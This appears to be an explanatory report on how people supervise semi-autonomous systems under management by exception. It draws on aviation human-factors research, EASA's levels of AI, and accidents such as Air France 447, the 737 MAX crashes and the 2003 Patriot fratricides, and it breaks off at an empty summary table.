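# Human oversight of semi-autonomous AI systems under management by exception: detecting errors and intervening in time

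## What is management by exception, and what does it ask of a human supervisor?

Management by exception divides work between a person and a semi-autonomous system, which chooses and carries out actions itself within limits but which the person can override. The system acts without asking first, while the person watches or waits for an alert and intervenes only when needed. Factory managers used the idea before engineers applied it to machines, and it now shapes the work of airline pilots, air-defence crews, drivers of partly automated cars and programmers who hand tasks to AI coding agents.

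Suppose an airliner is cruising at 33,000 feet and air traffic control sends a message clearing it to 35,000. One autopilot displays the new altitude but keeps the aircraft level until the pilot presses a button to accept. Another displays the new altitude and starts the climb ten seconds later unless the pilot stops it. The two designs produce much the same flight if the pilot is attentive, but if the pilot is busy on the radio, the first aircraft stays level and the second one climbs. The autopilot that waits is safer if the clearance was a mistake, but more dangerous if the climb was meant to keep the aircraft clear of other traffic.

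Under management by exception, a system carries out its chosen action unless the human supervisor intervenes. An autopilot, for example, climbs unless the pilot stops it. Under management by consent, the autopilot would propose the climb and wait for the pilot's approval, so a pilot who did nothing would block it.

*Automation management strategies* reports a survey of 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred management by consent, in which the system asks before acting. The reason they gave most often was control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception under high time pressure or workload, and for less critical tasks. Delegating minor tasks makes sense, but delegating for lack of time is harder to justify, because a pilot who is too rushed to approve an action is probably too rushed to check it. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*,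 cites a 1999 simulator study in which time pressure significantly reduced pilots' ability to detect problems in how automation carried out air traffic control clearances.

### Sheridan's ten levels

Consent and exception are two points on a longer scale, which the engineer Thomas Sheridan devised to describe how much of a decision a computer takes over. The National Research Council's *Automation* (1997), a chapter on air traffic control, reproduces it. In paraphrase, and with the matching arrangement added, it runs:

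| Level | What the computer does | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Manual work |
| 2 | Lists all the possible actions | Advice |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | Advice |
| 4 | Suggests one action | Advice |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | Consent |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Exception |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Exception, if the person can still override |
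| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Exception, if the person can still override |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | Exception, if the person can still override |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Full autonomy |

Level 6 is the autopilot with the ten-second delay. Higher levels fit management by exception less well. The National Research Council reads level 7 as one where the operator learns of the decision but cannot influence it, which would be notification instead. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018) defines management by exception differently for drones, as an arrangement in which the system begins to carry out its decision and the operator can still override it. Sheridan's levels have no separate place for that case, because they sort systems by who decides and who gets told, not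 by whether anyone can halt an action already under way. This matters in practice because a pilot who misses the ten-second window can still level the aircraft off a few hundred feet higher, while a crew that misses the window before a missile launch may have no way to call the missile back, and so may have only the veto period in which to intervene.

The supervisor must also be able to override the system. The National Research Council distinguishes a system's autonomy, its capacity to carry out many operations after a single early instruction, from its authority, its power to do things that the operator cannot override. Pilots of the Airbus A320 cannot override the software that keeps the aircraft inside its flight limits unless they turn off certain flight control computers. The Boeing 777 has softer limits, which its crew can exceed. Management by exception can work with any amount of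 autonomy, but the more authority a system has, the less its supervisor can override.

More fundamentally, Dekker and Woods (1999) object in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* that neither the scale nor most of the writing about it describes the mental work of deciding when to move from one level to another. Newer schemes exist, such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's levels of AI, but a supervisor at level 6 or 7 still has to work out when to step in, and labeling the level doesn't help with that decision.

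### From the factory office to the cockpit

Management by exception predates AI. In *Shop Management*, Taylor (1911) described an "exception principle" under which the manager would receive only condensed reports comparing results with past averages or standards. An assistant would first mark the exceptions, both the especially good and the especially bad, so that the manager could see in a few minutes how the works were doing. This would leave time for broader questions of policy and for studying the character and fitness of the most important subordinates. Taylor contrasted this with managers who feel in close touch with the business because every detail crosses their desk for an initial or a stamp.

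In the mid-1970s engineers built the same arrangement with machines and named it supervisory control. A person gives goals to a computer, which handles the moment-to-moment control through its own sensors and motors. One early use was remote work under the sea. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms at different degrees of automation. In Dekker and Woods's account, the computer took over the job of Taylor's assistant, going over the data before any of it reached the person in charge.

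Management by exception then spread to cockpits, where it raised doubts. Wiener (1985) observed in *Cockpit Automation* that the new equipment was so dependable that pilots' ability to monitor it effectively had become questionable. Three years later, in a passage that Dekker and Woods quote, Wiener set out the exception principle for automated systems. He advised that when things are going to plan, systems should "leave the managers alone" and not send them messages about normal conditions, while lower-level managers or computers flag the exceptions.

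A pilot often has less time to respond than a works manager, who could read the summary an hour late without much harm. But in both Taylor's version and the cockpit version, the supervisor waits for reports. Dekker and Woods cite research on supervisory control and cooperative work which found that effective supervisors instead go looking for information, both about the process and about how well others are managing it. If that is right, a supervisor whom the designers leave undisturbed, as the principle advises, is badly placed to do the job.

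### What counts as an exception

For Taylor, an exception was a departure from an average. Dekker and Woods, who later tested management by exception with working air traffic controllers, argue that this conflates anomalies with exceptions. They define an anomaly as a departure of the controlled process from what is normal or expected, and an exception as a judgement that the person or machine handling the situation is not coping or soon will not.

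Their example is a loss of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Suppose two aircraft are on converging courses in airspace where crews are responsible for keeping their own distance. The predicted loss of separation is an anomaly. If both crews have seen it and one is already turning away, the controller has no exception to deal with, and a sudden instruction from the ground could disrupt a good solution. The situation becomes an exception if neither crew has reacted, or if a radio failure stops them agreeing on who should turn.

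A computer can predict the distance between the aircraft, but Dekker and Woods write that it is much more difficult to take into account how well the crews' own actions will resolve the conflict. An alarm based on distance therefore detects anomalies, and somebody still has to judge whether each one is an exception. To do so, they have to understand the agents as well as the process, which may be why Taylor wanted managers to spend their free time studying their subordinates.

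When the subordinate is a machine, the supervisor must catch two kinds of problem. One is erroneous behaviour, in which the system takes a wrong action because of a fault, bad input or a false picture of the world. Olson describes the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, in Colombia. Air traffic control had cleared the crew to fly directly to a point named Rozo. The crew entered "R" in the flight management computer, which holds the route and steers the aircraft along it, but "R" was a radio beacon near Bogotá, roughly 100 miles away in the opposite direction. The computer turned the aircraft almost completely around while it was descending among mountains, and the aircraft hit the ground. No component had failed, and the computer was correctly following the crew's mistaken entry.

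The other kind is an out-of-competence condition, a situation the system was not designed, trained or tested to handle. The system's actions can look right for some time. Olson describes a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost an engine off San Francisco at an altitude it could not hold on the remaining three. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot kept the wings level by applying more and more control force, but the crew had little indication of how much. When they disengaged it, the force they suddenly needed surprised them, and the aircraft fell 30,000 feet before they recovered. Olson notes that human performance often degrades gradually, which gives colleagues time to notice and compensate, whereas machines often fail without warning.

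These cases call for different checks. To catch the turn towards Bogotá, the crew had to compare the aircraft's heading with their own idea of where it should be going. On the 747, the wings were level, as they should have been, and the evidence was the falling speed and the shrinking margin. One kind of trouble can also lead to the other, because a system that has left the conditions it can handle will often start to take wrong actions. A supervisor who waits for those actions loses some of the time available to intervene.

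### Noticing, diagnosing, deciding and acting

Oversight of either kind of trouble is a chain of four steps. The supervisor notices that something is wrong, diagnoses what it is, decides whether and how to intervene, and acts. All of this has to fit into the time available, which is the interval between the first sign of trouble and the last moment at which intervention still prevents harm:

*t*(notice) + *t*(diagnose) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) ≤ time available

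The time available to intervene starts running when the first sign of a problem appears, whether or not anyone sees it, so a supervisor who notices late has less time for everything else. At Cali, the crew took almost a minute to realise they were flying nearly 180 degrees off course.

Oversight fails if any one step fails, even when the others succeed. In April 1994 an Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya, Japan, when the copilot accidentally engaged the autopilot's go-around mode, which abandons a landing and climbs away. The autopilot trimmed the nose up while the pilots pushed it down to continue the approach. They clearly noticed that something was wrong, since they were fighting the controls. But as Olson recounts, they could not work out that the autopilot's trim was the cause, so they did not find the remedy, which was to disengage the autopilot. The design at that time also prevented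 them from overriding the autopilot by pushing against it. The aircraft pitched up almost to the vertical, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

In other cases, the supervisor fails at the first step, noticing the problem. In some flight management computers, changing the landing runway deletes the altitude restrictions that the crew entered for the descent. Pilots do not expect this, so they often do not check for it, and the aircraft then misses an altitude assigned by air traffic control. Olson attributes such lapses partly to how pilots monitor automated aircraft. They look at particular indications to confirm what they expect, so they may miss an unexpected action that shows up elsewhere.

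A supervisor can see a problem and still fail at deciding what to do. Dekker and Woods retell a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants at Hoogovens, in the Netherlands. The supervisors could see little of what the control system was doing, and they did not know how a manual correction would interact with the automatic one already under way. They often let anomalies escalate. Acting on a decision can mean reprogramming the automation as well as taking manual control. In one study that Olson cites, more than 75 per cent of the problems that pilots reported in overriding automation came from difficulty in reprogramming it, not from difficulty in taking manual control. In some phases of flight, such as an automatic landing in very poor visibility, the pilot cannot fly by hand and can correct the system only by giving it new instructions.

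Because all four steps must succeed, moderate reliability at each step gives poor reliability overall. If each step succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, all four would succeed about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). These figures are only illustrative, and assuming independence is optimistic, since time lost at one step makes the later ones harder. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, find the same dependence in AI governance. They treat the ability to detect failures as the fundamental requirement of oversight, but an alert about an anomaly prevents harm only if the person who receives it has some means of control. They also warn that a person whose job is to approve a predetermined decision gives an automated process only the appearance of human oversight.

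Policy documents often call such a person a "human in the loop", a phrase that covers very different jobs. Barshi (2024) separates them in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*. People are in the loop when they control the machine directly, like a driver working the gears in city traffic. They are on the loop when they supervise automation and must be ready to intervene if it fails, as anyone managing by exception does. Human-factors researchers generally use "out of the loop" for a supervisor who has lost track of what the system is doing and why, and is slow to resume control.

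The hard part for a supervisor is moving from "on the loop" to "in the loop", from monitoring the system to controlling it. This tends to happen when the situation is already going wrong and the supervisor has not been handling the controls. According to Olson, as automation took over the direct control of aircraft, pilots made fewer wrong control actions but more often failed to act when they should have. Barshi illustrates what supervision requires with a coffee maker that somebody has to watch all night. The machine would need to show which state it was in. The supervisor would get very little sleep and would have to know the order of those states, when each change was due and what might prevent it.

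## How does oversight differ between collaborating with an AI system and supervising it?

Some designers try to avoid the late switch from monitoring to controlling by keeping the person involved in the work throughout. In a collaborative arrangement, the person and the system share a goal and each do part of the task, and the division of work can change along the way. In a supervisory arrangement, such as management by exception, the system does the task and the person oversees it. People can catch errors in either arrangement, but they see different evidence and differ in how much they must learn before they can take over.

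### Where the European regulator draws the lines

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines both collaboration and supervision in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, which sorts AI systems into three levels. At Level 1, the system informs or advises, and the person decides. At Level 2, the system can choose and carry out actions, but the person oversees them all and can override any. At Level 3, the system has full authority, and either a person monitors it remotely or nobody monitors it. EASA uses "authority" to mean the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval, which is weaker than the National Research Council's sense of a power that the operator cannot override.

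Three of the sublevels matter for oversight:

| EASA level | Who does what | Shared picture of the situation | The person's authority | EASA's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2A, cooperation | Fixed in advance | Not required | Full | A pilot abandons a landing that the system had decided to continue |
| 2B, collaboration | Changes in real time | Required | Partial | A pilot shares the flying with a virtual co-pilot and talks to it in ordinary language |
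| 3A, safeguarded advanced automation | The system decides and acts | Not specified | Limited, upon alerting | An operator overseeing a fleet of drones ends one drone's flight after an alert |

At Level 2A the AI system helps the pilot reach the pilot's own goal, while at Level 2B the two share a goal. EASA illustrates Level 2B with a descent, where the shared goal is to manage the flight profile and the task is to bring the aircraft down. The AI system controls the speed, using the throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot controls the aircraft's attitude and trim. A task can pass from one to the other during the flight, but it never belongs to both at once. EASA adds that an AI system has a "situation representation" rather than real awareness, so "shared situation awareness" is a convenient phrase for a match between the system's representation and the pilot's awareness.

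These levels do not correspond exactly to management by consent and management by exception. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, notes that people sometimes call Level 3A management by exception. But it classes as Level 2A a prototype assistant for airport towers that works out the order in which aircraft should use a single runway. The assistant puts its new order into effect if the controller does nothing for a short time, which is level 6 on Sheridan's scale and so management by exception. EASA's level therefore shows how much authority a system has, but not what the system will do while the controller is looking elsewhere.

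The 2024 document defined Level 3A but deferred the guidance for it. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 for comment. It extends the framework to Level 3 and to operations where the human is "remotely present, or not present". *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a guide to the new issue's opening chapters, describes two forms of oversight for these cases. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent technical system emulates a watchful human. EASA intends both to satisfy the EU AI Act's requirement for effective human oversight. That seems doubtful for delegated oversight, since no person is there to notice or decide anything. Remote oversight keeps a person involved, but that person will normally learn of a problem only if the software detects it first.

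The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, holds that human operators must remain the sole decision-making authority, as Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports. Taken literally, that would rule out Level 2B as well as Level 3, because a Level 2B system makes some decisions on its own.

### One fault under three arrangements

EASA's descent example can show how the four steps of oversight (noticing, diagnosing, deciding and acting) differ between arrangements. Suppose the airspeed sensor that the AI system relies on starts to read too high. The system closes the throttles and extends the airbrakes to reduce a speed that was already correct, and the aircraft slows towards a stall. The analysis below is inferred from EASA's definitions and the physics of flight, not taken from a trial.

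Under Level 2B, the pilot controls the aircraft's attitude by hand. As the speed drops, the pilot has to raise the nose further and keep retrimming to stay on the same descent path, and so gets evidence of the problem without deciding to check anything. The pilot may well notice before the system does, although a good collaborative system could also report that the pilot's inputs do not fit its speed reading. To find the cause, the pilot still has to deliberately check the throttles, the airbrakes and a second airspeed indicator. The takeover is small because the pilot is already flying and only needs to take back the speed task.

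The same involvement can also hide the fault. A busy pilot may hold the path by raising the nose a little at a time and never ask why it takes so much effort. The pilot is then compensating for the fault without noticing it, much as the autopilot on the China Airlines 747 kept the wings level while the safety margin shrank.

At Level 2A, the pilot gets less of this incidental evidence if the system's fixed share of the work includes attitude as well as speed. The pilot gets feedback on each action and knows what the system was supposed to do, so might notice an unexpected airbrake movement. But EASA does not require the pilot and the system to share a picture of the situation at this level, so the pilot has to find out the system's estimate of the aircraft's speed separately. The pilot is more likely than the system to notice a problem, and can then override the system without negotiating,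 but may have to take over several tasks at once.

Under Level 3A, the same fault could occur on one of a dozen drones that a remote operator oversees. The operator feels nothing and sees nothing unusual unless the software raises an alert or they happen to open that drone's display. If the alert depends on the faulty sensor, it may never come. If it does come, the trouble has already started, and the operator still has to learn where the drone is, what it was doing and what has failed. The decision may be simpler, since in EASA's example the operator just ends the drone's flight, whereas somebody would have to fly an aircraft with passengers aboard.

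So collaborating with the system should help most with noticing errors, and mainly when the person's share of the work is physically connected to the part that fails. If the pilot's share were talking to air traffic control, a false speed reading would not affect that work, so doing it would not help the pilot notice the error.

### Controllers who control and controllers who watch

Metzger and Parasuraman (2001) tested part of this with air traffic controllers. *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control* describes the experiment in detail. The background was Free Flight, a proposal to make pilots responsible for keeping their aircraft apart, which would leave controllers monitoring traffic they no longer directed.

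Certified controllers worked simulated traffic in both an active and a monitoring role, once with about 11 aircraft and once with about 17. The study's detailed account gives 14 controllers, but its abstract gives 18. In the active role, they looked for conflicts, meaning aircraft on course to come too close together, and resolved them by issuing clearances. In the monitoring role, they only clicked a button to show they had seen a conflict. The experimenters reused the same traffic for both roles and rotated the sector boundaries, routes and call signs, so that any difference in results would come from the role rather than from easier conflicts.

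On average, controllers flagged a conflict 251 seconds ahead when they were in control and 197 seconds ahead when they were monitoring. Monitoring delayed them by 117.5 seconds in heavy traffic but did not delay them in moderate traffic.

Participants missed about 15 per cent of conflicts in moderate traffic and 65 per cent in heavy traffic, with no significant difference between active control and monitoring. Active control gave people more time to deal with the conflicts they found, but it did not help them find more. The extra time is still a large benefit, because two minutes can be enough to diagnose a conflict, decide what to do and give the instruction to turn. But people who stay involved in a task will not necessarily catch what a monitor misses.

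Mental workload rose with traffic but did not differ significantly between active control and monitoring. Metzger and Parasuraman suggest that active controllers found monitoring less demanding but also had to resolve conflicts. Workload may also have been too high in every condition for a difference to show. If this result holds elsewhere, it weakens a common argument for supervision, that handing over the task frees the person's attention.

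The experiment's results may not apply to AI, because the monitors were watching other people's decisions, not a machine's. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) argued that losing authority to pilots or to automation may have equivalent implications for how controllers work, but the experiment did not test that. The controllers were also new to airspace without fixed routes, and practice might narrow the gap. Those in the active role did ordinary air traffic control, with no AI partner. The study supports keeping people at work on the task, which is one part of collaboration, but it does not show whether they would do as well when sharing that task with a machine.

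It does fit a distinction that NASA researchers Neogi, Graydon and colleagues draw in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*. They point out that the much-cited Fitts report on the abilities of people and machines calls humans poor *passive* monitors, not poor monitors in general. If that is right, some of the weakness comes from the job designers give people, and a different job might reduce it.

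### Why pilots approve bad proposals

Management by consent seems like a middle course, because requiring people to approve every proposal should make them check it. The airline pilots surveyed in *Automation management strategies* preferred consent, and they had reason to be wary of automation, since 78.2 per cent said it had surprised them at some point. Many also found it too difficult to override, too easy to override, or both.

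Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested whether pilots check what an automated system plans to do when it asks for their consent. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances from air traffic control. Every descent contained a different conflict. In some, the clearance combined incompatible goals, and in others, the clearance was sound but the aircraft's automated systems were going to carry it out inappropriately.

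The pilots often failed to detect these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so did not block the machine's proposals or intervene. They did particularly badly when the problem lay in how the automation would carry out the clearance. Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, separated the two kinds of conflict because their earlier survey data suggested the difference mattered. Previous research had not examined this difference.

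A likely explanation is that the two kinds call for different knowledge. Pilots can find incompatible goals by reading the clearance carefully and comparing its parts. To find a bad implementation, they have to predict what the flight computer will do after they approve the clearance, for instance that it will delete their altitude restrictions when they change the runway. They can't learn this from the text of the clearance, so a pilot may check it conscientiously, find nothing wrong and accept it.

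These pilots failed because they did not notice the conflicts, not because they were reluctant to refuse. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, likewise found that pilots who could not detect conflicts failed to make informed decisions. They could have withheld their consent, but requiring it added little protection against an error they had not seen. Programmers who approve an AI agent's actions one by one face a similar difficulty.

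Under management by consent, the machine waits for approval, which protects a pilot who is too busy to look, provided that waiting is safe. If the pilot looks but misses the error, the machine carries out the bad plan, as it would under management by exception. Consent also differs from collaboration, because a pilot who only approves proposals may do none of the flying and so get none of the incidental evidence that flying provides.

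### What tests of newer systems have measured

Collaboration in EASA's sense has little operational history. According to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, no AI-based civil aviation system yet shares tasks autonomously with pilots or controllers while negotiating and changing priorities on its own initiative. Evidence about such collaboration comes from prototypes, several of them from HAIKU, a European research project.

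One HAIKU prototype reverses the usual roles by having software monitor the pilot. It is designed for a single pilot startled by an event such as a lightning strike, which can disrupt thinking for about 20 seconds. The software detects the startle from heart rate, breathing and other signals. It then tracks the pilot's eyes, compares their gaze with what the emergency procedure requires, and highlights the instrument that needs attention. In two rounds of simulation, it helped airline pilots quickly regain awareness and control. These results are encouraging for recovery after a surprise, but they concern software helping a pilot with a problem in the aircraft. They do not measure how well the pilot would catch the software's own mistakes, such as highlighting the wrong instrument.

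Another prototype helps a two-pilot crew choose a new airport when weather closes both the destination and the planned alternate. Crews normally need 12 to 15 minutes to weigh the fuel, the runways and the passengers' onward journeys. The assistant offers up to three airports in less than a minute, and the crew can question its choices before picking one. This saves valuable time, but the crew no longer learns why the other airports were rejected by comparing them itself. The pilots have to ask the assistant, just when they have been told that the decision need not take long.

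NASA-funded work comes closer to measuring error detection, though with simulated agents instead of people. Neogi and colleagues describe a computer model, built at Pennsylvania State University, of a drone service that delivers cookies. In one simulated day, five electric vehicles flew 30 missions (60 flights). One vehicle had a degraded battery and would eventually take off without enough energy to finish its trip. The researchers varied who had which information and when team members checked on one another.

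No version of the monitoring caught the bad battery without errors. Accuracy varied greatly with when the agents checked and how information was spread across the team. More monitoring also gave each agent more tasks and more information to pass to the others, and when agents got busy, they checked too late to help. The model cannot show how real operators would behave, but it does show that some of these failures can occur without human inattention, because a diligent agent will also miss the fault if it checks too early or without the right data.

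### What collaboration costs

The cookie drones illustrate one drawback of collaboration, the need for constant communication. A supervisor can leave a highly automated system alone when little is happening. Collaborators have to keep telling each other what they are doing, what they have seen and which tasks they are giving up, so EASA treats communication as essential to Level 2B but not to 2A. These messages compete with flying for attention. They are also easy to drop, because a skipped cross-check usually goes unnoticed when everything is going well, whereas putting off a task has immediate consequences. Neogi and colleagues note that airline crews guard against this with crew resource management, a set of teamwork practices that makes certain cross-checks an explicit duty. They suggest that mixed teams of people and machines may need something similar.

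Neogi and colleagues use the term authority–responsibility mismatch for cases where one agent is authorised to act and another is responsible for the result. The responsible agent must then monitor the other, which is an extra task. EASA's Level 2B seems to create such a mismatch, because the pilot has only partial authority but "consistently remains accountable for the operations". In the shared descent, the pilot is accountable for the throttles but is not supposed to operate them. To do that properly, the pilot has to supervise the speed task while performing the attitude task, so collaboration adds to the work of supervision instead of replacing it.

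At Level 3 the mismatch could run the other way, because the remote operator would have almost no part in the decisions and it is unclear who would be responsible for them. EASA (2026) acknowledged this problem in a September paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities and suggested that regulators ask who remains responsible when automation is advanced. It also warned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

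Two capable agents can also work against each other. At Nagoya, the pilots and the autopilot both controlled the aircraft's pitch, in opposite directions. EASA's rule that each task belongs to one party at a time should prevent this, but it does less about separate tasks that affect each other. If the pilot lowers the nose to descend faster, the speed rises, and the AI system may extend the airbrakes to slow the aircraft. Each is doing its own job correctly, but unless they have agreed whether the descent rate or the speed matters more, they can keep correcting for each other.

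Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have developed a hazard analysis for such cases, which Neogi and colleagues also describe. It searches for unsafe combinations of actions by several controllers, including gaps where nobody has the task, overlaps, and transfers that go wrong. A conventional analysis examines each agent separately, so it could find nothing wrong with either the pilot or the airbrakes. The group also examined 101 interactions in aerospace systems, some in service and some only planned. The planned ones tended to involve more of the complicated dynamics, such as shared or shifting authority. This suggests that designers are moving towards arrangements that are harder to analyse, though the sample came mostly from the literature on teaming and may overstate the trend.

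Collaboration is therefore reasonable when one person works with one system, can tell from their own share of the work how the rest is going, and has time to talk with the system. It suits a remote operator with a dozen drones much less well, because no one can help fly all twelve. That operator will have to supervise and rely on good alerts.

Some failures would leave a person unable to recover the system, whether they were collaborating with it or supervising it. Neogi and colleagues give the example of an electric aircraft with eight rotors that loses the control system coordinating them. It is unclear what a pilot could do to recover the aircraft, however closely the pilot was involved in the flight. They caution against relying on a pilot to rescue the aircraft when the pilot would lack the time, situational awareness or practised skill to respond.

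## What happened when pilots and air-defence crews had to catch faulty automation?

Official investigators have reconstructed several cases in which a crew had to catch an automated system's failure within minutes or seconds. In most, the system kept acting on false information and gave little sign of it. Such silent errors are hard to notice and diagnose. In one case, the system reached the limit of what it could handle, switched itself off and handed control to pilots who had been monitoring it. A sudden handover like this is easy to notice, but the supervisor has to diagnose the problem while already flying the aircraft.

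### Turkish Airlines 1951: engines that went to idle too early

On 25 February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 hit a field about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Amsterdam, killing nine of the 135 people aboard. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) traces the accident to one of the aircraft's two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The left altimeter gave a height of −8 feet during the approach and labelled that reading as usable.

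The autothrottle, which controls engine power, took its height reading from the left altimeter and would have switched to the right one only if the left had reported a fault. As the aircraft descended from 2,000 feet, the autothrottle therefore cut the engines to idle, as it normally does below 27 feet, just before touchdown. The autopilot was using the right altimeter, which was working, and kept the aircraft on the approach path by raising the nose further and further as the speed fell.

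A landing-gear warning had sounded several times over the previous ten minutes. A third pilot, aboard because the first officer was in training, remarked on the altimeter failure, and the captain agreed. But no manual or training course for pilots explained that the left altimeter fed the autothrottle, and the documentation implied that only the right altimeter mattered when the right autopilot was engaged. The word "RETARD" on both pilots' displays was the only direct sign of what the autothrottle was doing.

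The approach also made the error harder to notice. Air traffic control had turned the aircraft towards the runway closer in than usual, so the crew had to lose height and speed quickly, and for about 75 seconds they wanted the engines at idle. Then the speed fell below the 144 knots they had selected, and 24 seconds later the control column began to shake to warn of an approaching stall. During those 24 seconds the nose rose unusually high and the box around the airspeed began to flash amber, but all three pilots were busy with the landing checklist. The captain called out "500 feet" from a display that also showed the aircraft about 19 knots too slow.

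The first officer reacted to the shaking at once and pushed the throttles forward. The captain then took over the controls, and the autothrottle, still engaged, pulled the throttles back to idle. Nine seconds passed before the pilots selected full power. In simulator tests, normal recovery technique worked only within about five seconds of the warning. The crew therefore had roughly 100 seconds between the "RETARD" display and the last moment for a normal recovery, but noticed the loss of speed only in the last five.

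The crew could have escaped without understanding the fault. The airline's rules required them to abandon the landing if the approach was not stable at 1,000 feet, and this one was unstable because the engines were at idle and the checklist was unfinished. Such a rule lets a crew act without diagnosing the fault, provided they apply it even when the approach seems to be going well.

### Air France 447: an autopilot that switched itself off

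On 1 June 2009, Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, was cruising at about 35,000 feet when ice disrupted its airspeed measurements. The autopilot disconnected, and then so did the automatic control of engine power. The flight control computers also switched to a mode that lacked the usual protection against stalling. The captain was resting, so only the two copilots were in the cockpit. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012.

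An alarm announced the disconnection, and one copilot took the controls almost immediately. Eleven seconds later the other said, "we've lost the speeds". But the screen that lists faults did not show that the speed readings were unreliable. It listed consequences of the failure and a maximum speed but no minimum, which the BEA thinks could have led a crew to fear flying too fast. Neither copilot called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which starts with memorised settings for the aircraft's pitch and engine power.

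Instead, the copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, losing speed. The reading on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds, so part of the original fault had cleared before the greatest danger. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and lasted 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. An altitude alert had already been sounding for most of the time since the disconnection.

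The stall warning then stopped when the airspeed readings became invalid, although the aircraft was still stalled, and restarted when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. A pilot relying on the alarm could have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection and could not work out what was happening either. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than three minutes later, killing all 228 people aboard.

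The crew noticed the handover and took control at once, but they did not fully diagnose the problem, and their actions turned a brief loss of data into a stall. How fast a person takes over is therefore a poor predictor of whether the takeover will succeed.

### The 737 MAX: a hidden function and one bad sensor

In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the pilots were already flying by hand when the automation intervened. Boeing had added a function, MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which lowers the nose if the aircraft pitches up too far. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) describes how MCAS acted on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down for up to ten seconds, paused for five, and started again.

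The pilots of Lion Air 610, which crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, did not know that MCAS existed. They felt its effects and responded for several minutes, but could not diagnose the problem. According to the Indonesian investigation, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times. An alert for disagreement between the aircraft's two angle sensors might have given the pilots a clue, but Dekker and Woods report that it did not work on 80 per cent of the MAX fleet.

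Before Ethiopian Airlines 302 took off in March 2019, Boeing had told pilots to respond to an MCAS fault by switching off the electric trim, which MCAS used to move the tail, and turning a wheel by hand instead. The crew understood enough to switch off the trim as instructed, but the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the wheel too hard to turn. They switched the trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off. Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would counter such a fault within seconds. American investigators put more weight on the crew's actions, including their failure to reduce engine power, which let the speed build up. This crash and the earlier Lion Air crash killed 346 people in total.

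### Qantas 72: recovery without a diagnosis

In October 2008, Qantas 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, one of its three air data units began sending brief false spikes. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received warnings that they were flying both too slowly and too fast. About two minutes later, the flight control computers responded to false spikes as if they were real data and pushed the nose down.

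The captain pulled back on the stick. The aircraft seemed not to respond at first, and it lost 650 feet before it did. A second, smaller dive followed within three minutes. The crew declared an emergency and landed at Learmonth, still without knowing the cause. They had noticed the problem and responded correctly to what the aircraft was doing, and they were high enough to recover. But they could not have prevented the first dive, which threw people against the ceiling. More than 100 people were injured.

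### The Patriot batteries: seconds to disagree

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and recommends or launches missiles against them. In its automatic mode it fires unless an operator vetoes the engagement within seconds, which is management by exception with almost no time for diagnosis. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and, ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people.

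The public record is fuller for the Tornado, which was returning to its base in Kuwait. The British military inquiry found that Patriot had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The battery's electronic check for friendly aircraft got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired the Patriot missile themselves, so this engagement was closer to management by consent. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

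Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as over-reliance on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. The Patriot crew's training to react quickly and trust the system fits this definition, but they had little contradictory information to ignore. Their battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown a friendly aircraft returning. They failed to detect the error because nearly everything they could see came from the system they were supposed to check.

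A US Defense Science Board task force pointed out that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but that in Iraq there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile. A false alarm rate that a crew might accept under bombardment was much more dangerous among so many friendly flights.

### Silent errors and sudden handovers

| Case | How the system failed | Time to intervene | Where oversight broke or held |
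|---|---|---|---|
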